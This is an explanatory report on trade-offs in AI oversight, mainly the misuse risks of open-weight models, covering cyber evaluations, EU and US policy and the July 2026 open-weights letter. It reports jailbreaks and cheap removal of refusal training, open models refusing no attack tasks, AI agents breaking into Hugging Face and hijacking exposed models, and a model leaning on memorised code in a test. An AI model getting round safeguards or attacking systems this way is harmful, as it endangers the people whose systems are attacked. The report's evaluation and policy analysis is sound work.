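# Conflicts between safety, transparency, competition and privacy in AI oversight

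## What are the goals of AI oversight, and when do they conflict?

AI oversight is the work that governments, outside evaluators and developers do to find out what AI systems do and to correct or stop them. Outside evaluators are public or private organisations, other than the developer, that test a model or review the evidence for its safety. Two prominent ones, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies. Much of the work concerns frontier developers, the companies building models that are among the most capable at present.

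Policymakers want AI oversight to keep systems safe and secure, reveal how they work, bring more than a handful of companies into the market, and protect private information. Official lists of principles, such as those of the US standards agency NIST, the EU's expert group and the OECD, tend to set goals side by side. This is often harmless because the goals support each other. For example, a developer that cannot protect its model from theft will also struggle to keep it safe. The goals conflict when a measure that serves one damages another.

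### What each goal means

Safety means that an AI system does not harm its users, the people it makes decisions about, or society and the environment. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) defines it in roughly those terms. Harm can come from malfunction or from misuse, when somebody deliberately uses a working system to do harm. Developers try to limit misuse with safeguards such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Security means protecting the model and its data from theft, tampering and unauthorised access. Safety and security overlap, but a secure model can still give users dangerous advice.

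Privacy usually means that people control who sees information about them. In *Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) use a narrower sense for AI systems: preventing the leakage of sensitive data by algorithmic means, which they distinguish from protecting the data with a password. A model can leak data even if nobody breaks into the system. In a membership inference attack, for example, an outsider queries the model and infers from its answers whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Deleting names from the data does not reliably protect people, because an attacker with enough information from other sources can often work out who they are.

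Competition means that several developers contend for customers and that new ones can enter the market. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts agreements and conduct that hinder competition. This goal differs from the others because it concerns a whole market, whereas safety and privacy can be assessed for a single system.

Transparency covers both disclosing details about a system, such as its training data, training procedure and test results, and telling people that they are dealing with an AI. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) points out that agreeing that transparency matters does not settle what to disclose, to whom, or under what conditions.

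Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can give people real help making a poison. The public needs to know that the danger exists and what the developer has done about it, but publishing the test transcripts would reveal how to make the poison. Users need to know that they are talking to a machine, where it tends to fail, and who can read what they type. Outside evaluators need the transcripts, and perhaps a version of the model without its filters, to check the developer's account. Regulators need evidence strong enough to justify ordering a change and to defend the order in court.

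Transparency conflicts sharply with safety when information goes to the public, but only mildly when it goes to a vetted evaluator who can keep it confidential. The evaluator can be the greater risk to privacy, since raw logs may contain thousands of people's conversations, while a public summary need not expose any. Sanderson and colleagues suggest partial transparency to trusted parties, with more disclosure where there is more trust, and review by a trusted auditor where public disclosure is impossible.

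### Open models, closed models and what leaks out of them

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, notes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models. How much this matters depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. An earlier update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on closed models can also fail. In tests the update describes, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they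 had ten attempts.

Every answer from a closed model also reveals information that rivals can use to copy its abilities. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities, without needing access to the original's parameters. The chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, is a particularly informative output. Overseers can read it for signs of misbehaviour, but rivals can also train on it. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour, often requires access to the parameters, which security teams want to restrict.

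### Four kinds of conflict

A technical trade-off exists when no available design improves one goal without worsening another. A few such conflicts are mathematically proven; for instance, several common definitions of fairness between groups cannot all be satisfied at once. Most have no such proof and reflect only what engineers can build at present. A 2019 report for the Nuffield Foundation, a British research charity, distinguishes a "true dilemma", where the values themselves conflict, from a "dilemma in practice", which more time or better tools might resolve.

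Compatible goals can still compete for limited money or staff. Oversight capacity is the staff, skill, access and time that regulators and outside evaluators have for the systems they must examine. If a ten-person team spends March reading disclosure reports, it can't test models that month. A bigger budget would fix this without any new inventions.

In a legal conflict, a law discourages something that one of the goals of oversight requires. For example, two rival developers may want to warn each other about a dangerous flaw but hold back because they fear a competition authority will treat the warning as collusion. Engineers can do little about this, but a legislature could change the law, or the authority could state in writing what it will tolerate.

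An apparent conflict is one that a better design would remove. The Nuffield Foundation report gives the example of a company that claims it must sacrifice privacy without having properly studied whether it could reach its goal some other way.

Real disputes usually mix these kinds of conflict. Prégent and Grinbaum cite audit logs, the records of what a system did and for whom, as a measure that strengthens accountability and creates privacy risks. If an investigator cannot understand an incident without the user's exact words, there is a technical trade-off. If the logs go unread because the regulator has two analysts, the problem is a shortage of staff. A rule that makes companies delete user records after thirty days would add a legal conflict. If the investigator could have worked just as well from a log with the names removed and locked away separately, part of the conflict was only apparent.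 Treating the whole dispute as "privacy versus accountability" will probably lead to the wrong remedy.

### The trade-off frontier

Suppose a developer could release a new model in three ways. A panel scores each from 0 to 10 on two goals: how well outsiders can scrutinise the model, and how well the developer can control misuse. The scores are invented.

| Release option | Outside scrutiny | Control of misuse |
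|---|---|---|
| Open weights for everyone | 9 | 3 |
| Closed service, with deep access for vetted evaluators | 6 | 8 |
| Closed service, with no outside access | 2 | 7 |

The service with no outside access scores worse than vetted access on both goals. The panel reasoned that evaluators find holes in the safeguards that the developer misses. Vetted access and open weights form the trade-off frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, which is the set of options for which no alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Moving along the frontier improves one goal but worsens the other. For example, moving from vetted access to open weights gains 3 points of scrutiny and loses 5 points of control.

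To choose between the two, the panel must decide how much scrutiny and control each count. Let w be the weight on scrutiny and 1 − w the weight on control. Open weights then score 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w, and vetted access scores 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w, so open weights score higher when w exceeds 5/8. The service with no outside access scores 7 − 5w, which is lower than vetted access for every w from 0 to 1.

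This is a simple case of a ranking method described in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024), which warns that both the scores and the weights can be subjective. In the example, w = 0.6 favours vetted access and w = 0.7 favours open weights, and testing the model will not show which value of w is right.

The frontier also depends on which options the table includes. Without the middle row, the developer would seem to face a stark choice between scrutiny and control. Adding a design that scores 9 and 8 would remove the trade-off. A claim that a technical trade-off exists is a claim about every available design, so anyone making it should first look for other designs.

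### From principles to tensions

Academic work on these conflicts grew out of dissatisfaction with lists of AI ethics principles, which multiplied in 2017 and 2018. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) found that the lists overlapped heavily, but thought some of the agreement was superficial. Almost anyone can endorse AI for "the benefit of humanity", because the phrase commits them to so little. They argued that such principles risk postponing the debate about how to develop AI.

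A UK House of Lords committee held that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Taken literally, this rules out an algorithm that diagnoses a disease more accurately than doctors do but whose reasoning nobody can fully explain, even though many patients would choose it.

Whittlestone and colleagues proposed that the field study tensions instead, which they defined as any conflict, "whether apparent, contingent or fundamental", in which pursuing one value appears to require giving up another. If the trade-off is unavoidable, they wanted a political decision with wide public involvement, not one based on cost-benefit analysis alone. If it exists only in practice, society can accept the sacrifice now or delay the technology while researchers look for a better option. During a delay, people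 whom the technology would have helped go without it.

Sanderson and colleagues turned the proposal into a list of ten interactions among accuracy, robustness (reliable performance under varied conditions, including attack), fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. Not all ten are trade-offs, since privacy and robustness can reinforce each other, and transparency can expose unfairness and so create pressure to fix it. Some interactions depend on circumstances. For example, training a model to resist attack may raise its accuracy when the training set is small but tends to lower it when the set is large.

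The catalogue entry most relevant to oversight is the conflict between transparency and both privacy and robustness. Details of a model's architecture and training can help an attacker to make it malfunction, or to re-identify people in its data. The catalogue also includes the standard objection from computer security, where critics deride reliance on secrecy as "security through obscurity" and doubt that it works.

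Cresswell takes a harsher view in a review of fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement. The review reports harmful interactions between every pair, usually in both directions. The effect of differential privacy, a privacy technique, on fairness has its own literature. Training a model to withstand hostile inputs can increase the influence of individual records on it, which makes it easier for attackers to infer whether a record was in the training data (membership inference). Cresswell cites an experiment in which all six such defences tested raised the attackers' success rate. Explanations can also leak this information. One popular method explains a decision by fitting a simple model to the system's behaviour around that case, and the fit differs according to whether the case was in the training data.

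Cresswell's review found harmful interactions everywhere, even though it considered only a narrow choice of techniques for each aspect, and Cresswell reasonably infers that such interactions are pervasive. However, the review set out to find harms and left out positive interactions, so it doesn't show how the two balance. A harmful interaction can also be too small to matter, and Cresswell advises practitioners to estimate the likelihood and severity of each one before worrying about it. Cresswell also asks theorists for impossibility results, so that engineers know when to stop looking for a design that satisfies everybody.

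Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* that the goals conflict because each requires a model's behaviour to stay the same under some change. Fairness requires this when a person's sex or age changes, privacy when one person's record is added to or removed from the training data, and robustness when the model moves to a new environment. Optimising for accuracy encourages a model to use any pattern that predicts well, including patterns it must ignore to meet the other goals. A trade-off is unavoidable when the requirements are incompatible, but knowledge of cause and effect can soften a requirement that a developer has enforced too crudely.

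They illustrate this with a simulation of hospital readmissions. Age affects the prediction legitimately through laboratory results, and unfairly through the patient's type of insurance. A standard fairness method weakened both effects and reduced accuracy. Adding noise to all the data for privacy also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still recover the insurance type. A model given the causal structure removed only the unfair effect, and did best on fairness, privacy and explainability.

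However, Binkyte and colleagues used synthetic data and chose the set-up to show the problem clearly. They also decided in advance that insurance was an unfair route and laboratory results a fair one, but people in a real hospital might disagree about exactly that. They accept that some tensions will remain, including the loss of usefulness that often comes with stronger privacy.

The 2023 catalogue and the two later papers deal mainly with properties of a single system, often one that sorts cases into categories, and none of them includes competition as a goal. Their methods for sorting conflicts work well enough for AI oversight, but their findings are of little help with questions such as whether rival companies should share safety results.

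### Trade-offs as an excuse

A company that wants to do less can use trade-offs as an excuse. It can announce that privacy and safety conflict, pick whichever is cheaper, and call the result a balance. Sanderson and colleagues (2024) raise this concern. They write that the crudest way to resolve a tension is to let one goal completely override the other, and they link that habit to "ethics washing", where a company makes a minimal effort for the sake of appearances.

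The worry is fair, but ignoring trade-offs would not help. Whittlestone and colleagues observe that regulation written to protect one value can inadvertently compromise others when nobody has acknowledged the conflict. A better response is to make it harder to claim that a trade-off is necessary. Prégent and Grinbaum have trainees look for measures that serve several goals, then justify any remaining sacrifice. The 2024 paper borrows a stricter, six-condition test from medical ethics and recommends that developers document their decisions.

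A bank might want to add face images to a login system that already uses voices, which would improve accuracy but expose more personal data. To put accuracy ahead of privacy, the bank must have a stronger justification for doing so than for the reverse, and the images must have a realistic chance of achieving their purpose. There must also be no morally preferable alternative, which the bank would struggle to show if it had never considered a second password. Finally, the bank must intrude on privacy as little as the purpose allows, minimise the damage, and treat the affected customers impartially.

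The test's proponents admit it has a weakness. Developers apply the conditions by their own judgement, so two teams facing the same conflict may reach opposite answers. AI development also lacks the professional accountability that supports such tests in medicine. A company that assesses itself can probably satisfy all six conditions on paper. The conditions start to constrain the company when someone outside it can read its justification and reject it.

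## How much harder do open weights make it to control misuse?

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders examine it more closely than any disclosure report would allow. It also ends the developer's control over who uses the model and for what, though it weakens some safeguards more than others.

### What remains of each safeguard

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It does this by changing the model's weights, so people who download the weights also get this safeguard. But according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, anyone who has the weights can often reverse the training easily.

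Filters are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The developer runs them on its own servers, so a downloaded copy of the model comes without them. Whoever runs the copy can add new ones, which a bank will probably do but a ransomware gang won't. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the French developer Mistral has released a small filter for this purpose.

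Developers also can't monitor a copy running on private hardware, because it sends nothing back to them. Logging and access control become the job of the organisation running the model, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. That works when a company is supervising its staff, but not when the organisation itself means harm. Account bans also lose their effect, because a banned user can download the model.

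A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. It can shut down its own service and delete the download page, but other people keep their copies, and the developer cannot repair those either. Closed models also have flaws. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But as The Next Web notes, the developer of a closed model can patch it for everyone.

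A developer has full control over access to a model until it releases the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai judged its new model, GLM-5.3, so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), selected security partners got access first. Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

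Tests of recent open-weight models have found weak safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. Anthropic researchers tested GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, and got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI also found weak safeguards in GLM-5.2.

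Open weights are only partly to blame for how easy GLM-5.3 was to misuse. When researchers at Epoch AI, a research organisation, used the model to build attacks, they triggered no safeguards at any company hosting it, including Z.ai. Z.ai could have put filters on its own service but apparently had none that caught this. A closed GLM-5.3 with the same safeguards would have been about as easy to misuse in its first week, but Z.ai could have tightened those safeguards the following week.

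### What users, researchers and rivals gain

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so patient records never reach the developer. It can also adapt the model to its work and count on it staying the same, because no supplier can change or retire it. For the same reason, the developer can't withdraw the model if others misuse it.

Open weights also help researchers, because some safety research needs them, including work by AISI's own Model Transparency team. Start-ups can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and rival hosts can compete to run it. More than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) on sale in 2025 were open-weight, according to the OECD's *AI openness*. *AI openness* also warns of a privacy risk, because models may memorise sensitive material from their training data and publishing the weights risks exposing it.

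CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed in an earlier overview that open models can both help and hinder oversight. Outsiders can study the model itself, but they can learn how people use it only if those people tell them, which criminals won't do.

### How far behind are open models?

The best models at hacking have so far been closed, so defenders get some warning. They can see what a closed model does, and perhaps use it to fix their systems, before anyone can download an equally capable model. AISI's July 2026 study measured how much warning this gives them.

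The first part used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as web exploitation or cryptography. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 practitioners and 8 experts with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

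The second part used simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older.

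AISI concluded from these results that open models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. It had estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier. V4-Pro therefore trailed the frontier by more than seven months on that test.

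The open models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ. Low prices are one of the main benefits of competition, but they also help attackers.

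AISI gives several reasons for caution. It did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalls, the result doesn't show whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. The study covers only cyber abilities. AISI also does not claim that open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

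CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, broadly agreed. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model's cyber ability level with that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but put its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

### Kimi K3

Later that month the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), first released on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights.

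On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached 28.5. ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives credit for partial progress towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

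Kimi K3 was thus well behind the frontier, but it completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models. An attacker cares more about the best attempt than the average one. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. The true rate is very uncertain, since one success in ten is compatible with anything from below 1% to above 40%. On a real network, failed attempts would also alert the defenders.

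Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public cannot get the 28.5-step performance just by signing up. The assessment was preliminary, and its ExploitBench part covered only one kind of task.

### Marginal risk

Some of the harm that people could do with Kimi K3 was possible before its release, so it does not count towards the model's marginal risk. The OECD recommends comparing the risk of releasing a model's weights with the risk of keeping the model closed, or with the risk from other tools such as search engines. If people can already get the same help elsewhere, publishing the weights adds little risk.

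How much an open-weight model adds to what attackers can already do depends heavily on which models count as already available to them. Kimi K3 completed six more steps on The Last Ones than GLM-5.2, which anybody could download, but it added nothing compared with the best US models, which were 11.5 steps ahead. The second comparison ignores the safeguards on closed models. Those safeguards do fail, as the tests in the *International AI Safety Report* found, but an attacker who gets past one still risks detection and a ban. A fair estimate would have to discount the closed models for this, by an amount nobody knows.

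Repeated comparisons also let small increases add up to a large one, a problem OECD calls the "boiling frog" effect. Suppose a regulator allowed any release that advanced the best open model by no more than six steps. Starting from GLM-5.2's 11 steps, three releases could take open models to 17, 23 and 29, slightly past the US models in the July test. Each release would pass, although a direct jump from 11 to 29 would not. OECD therefore advises using marginal risk as one part of a wider assessment. A fixed limit on total capability would be one way to prevent this gradual increase.

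### GLM-5.3 and the moving frontier

Within weeks, GLM-5.3 had overtaken Kimi K3 as the most concerning open model. In September, CAISI found that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues put it in the same class as Anthropic's Mythos Preview because both could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

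Irregular, an AI security firm, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had scored zero on this suite.

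Some of GLM-5.3's other scores probably overstate its ability. Irregular also tested whether it could find flaws planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that the firm reviewed, the model had used code it memorized in training. Memorized code would be less helpful to an attacker looking for unknown flaws in unfamiliar software.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on a combined index of cyber benchmarks. This is a longer lag than Fasano and colleagues' comparison with Mythos Preview suggests. Neither method is the same as AISI's, so the differences are not good evidence of a trend, but there is no clear sign that the gap has kept shrinking since July.

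Closed models have also improved. In December 2026 AISI reported a test on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run. If open models stay about half a year behind, they will grow more dangerous as closed models improve, and people will be able to download one with similar abilities by the middle of 2027.

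### What a shorter lag costs defenders

Suppose a closed model reveals a weakness in widely used software, and repairs begin that day. If fixing it everywhere takes T months and an open model with the same ability arrives after L months, the weakness is then exposed for T − L months, or not at all if L is larger. If repairs take nine months, a lag of 4 to 7 months leaves two to five months of exposure, and a lag of 6 to 10 months leaves zero to three.

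| Lag of open models | Exposure, 3-month repair | Exposure, 9-month repair | Exposure, 18-month repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | none | 5 months | 14 months |
| 6 months | none | 3 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | none | 2 months | 11 months |
| 10 months | none | none | 8 months |

A shorter lag matters for hospitals, factories and others that are slow to fix their software, but not for software that updates itself within weeks. The calculation also holds only if defenders can use the closed model during the head start. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

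Once a capable open model is available, though, defenders get no head start on weaknesses discovered later. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this at Epoch AI with the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, publishes fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built a web page that copied a file from the computer of anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

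Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Setting up the experiment had cost more than $100,000. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about the same total spending.

Ament and colleagues advise software makers to release faster and to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. An open-source project that keeps fixes private gives up some transparency to protect its users.

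### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

By July 2026 there were reports that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 200 companies and organisations responded by signing an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. The signatories included Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA, but not Anthropic.

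The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training their own models or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect more competition among developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. Customers avoid dependence on one supplier and keep control of their data. The signatories admit that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, which can break in ways outsiders cannot detect.

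Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect US AI companies from competition but would do nothing about criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate US businesses. He proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, as well as tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation.

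Both sides oppose a blanket ban and want targeted rules against unlawful copying of closed models, so they disagree less than the publicity suggested. Both also have money at stake. Many signatories sell the chips, cloud services and applications that cheap models make more valuable, while Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free open-weight models.

Their main disagreement is about defence. Amodei rejects the idea that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite at least as likely. The signatories made a weaker claim than the one he rejects. They wrote that open models broaden defensive capability and that openness "may be" an important path to safety, but they did not compare the gains to defenders with the gains to attackers. Their argument is incomplete without that comparison, because a release could help every defender and still help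 attackers more. While it remains unknown which side gains more, the signatories want to avoid premature restrictions and tie protections to demonstrated harms, whereas Amodei wants tests before release.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Open-weight models have helped defenders. Z.ai says it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

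Project Glasswing found more vulnerabilities than Z.ai without releasing any weights, so these examples do not show that defenders need open models. Defenders do need access to a capable model, but a small company testing its own network may meet the same refusals that stopped SaferAI's benchmark, and it may not qualify for a vetted programme. Open weights help such defenders most, and the case for open weights weakens as vetted programmes admit more of them.

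SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. He points out that a hospital, unlike a ransomware crew, cannot change tactics in a week. This seems right for organisations that patch slowly, and the nine-month example shows why, but it is less convincing for a browser that updates every week. Ament and colleagues, who have some of the best evidence of what an attacker could do, make no claim about the overall balance.

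The record of actual misuse hasn't settled the matter. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls writing that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert, whose newsletter signed the July letter, largely stands by the earlier view but is now "nervous about it". A disclosure shows that somebody, possibly a defender, found a flaw. Lambert also notes that an exploit is only one step towards harm. The Firefox attack, for instance, works only if people visit the attacker's page.

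*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over other people's exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. But attackers can hijack access to closed models too, so this case doesn't show how much harder open weights make it to control misuse.

Counting known cases will probably understate the misuse of open models. Anthropic could document an espionage campaign run largely by AI because the attackers used its service. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expects criminal groups to manage teams of hacking agents on privately run models, where no developer can see them. Investigators might find the damage but never learn which model was used. The shortage of known cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it counts against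 predictions of immediate, widespread disaster.

According to a commentary in Lawfare, keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and governments should concentrate on strengthening defences. Stronger defences are worth having whether or not the battle can be won. But even if every capability eventually spreads, a delay of several months gives slow organisations time to repair their systems.

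Amodei's argument is most worrying when applied to biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, and that a defence would take years even in the best case. A lag of six months would then help very little.

There is much less evidence about biology than about hacking. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and attempted all the dual-use ones. Answering questions well does not show that a model can help a novice succeed in a laboratory, where practical skill and materials also matter. The OECD described biological and chemical misuse of open weights as possible but uncertain because the evidence was limited. That uncertainty is a reason to run Amodei's tests before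 release, since a developer cannot recall the weights if it discovers the danger afterwards.

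## How do governments treat open-weight models?

Because nobody can recall published weights, a government that wants to control an open-weight model has to act mainly before release. The European Union's binding rules are lenient towards open models until they become highly capable. The United States relies on a voluntary review that reportedly leaves open models out. China promotes them but has not decided how much to control them.

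### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places four main duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model as open source are exempt from the two documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the data summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

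Some open-weight models do not qualify. The provider must publish information on the model's architecture and use along with the weights, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to negotiate separate terms.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. A provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it (including by simulating attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model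 from theft. Publishing weights can replace some paperwork, but it does not reduce misuse. Under the Act's preamble, openness is therefore not a sufficient reason to exempt these models.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

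The Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the provider of an open-weight model cannot control copies already downloaded. Providers therefore have to comply mostly before release, by deciding carefully what to leave out of the training data, how hard to test, and whether to publish the weights at all. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk criterion. According to the preamble, this notice matters especially for planned open-source releases, because compliance is harder to secure after release. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, the measures against weight theft no longer apply once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then obtain them.

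These rules probably won't apply to someone who removes a model's safeguards. The Commission's guidelines treat a person who modifies a model as a new provider if the change uses more than about a third of the computing that went into the original. Modifications costing an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises a US congressional report. That sum buys far less than a third of the computing used to train a frontier model. Criminal law still applies to what the person does with the modified model, but the AI Act makes the original provider responsible for anticipating such changes.

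### Voluntary review in the United States

In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence on marginal risk was too weak to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and act if a model crossed them. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* also discussed stronger measures, such as requiring an agency to approve a model's licence before release. Supporters of restrictions hoped, for example, to keep models trained on biological data away from people who might build weapons.

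President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June, set up a narrower scheme. It directed agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, and it does not mention open weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

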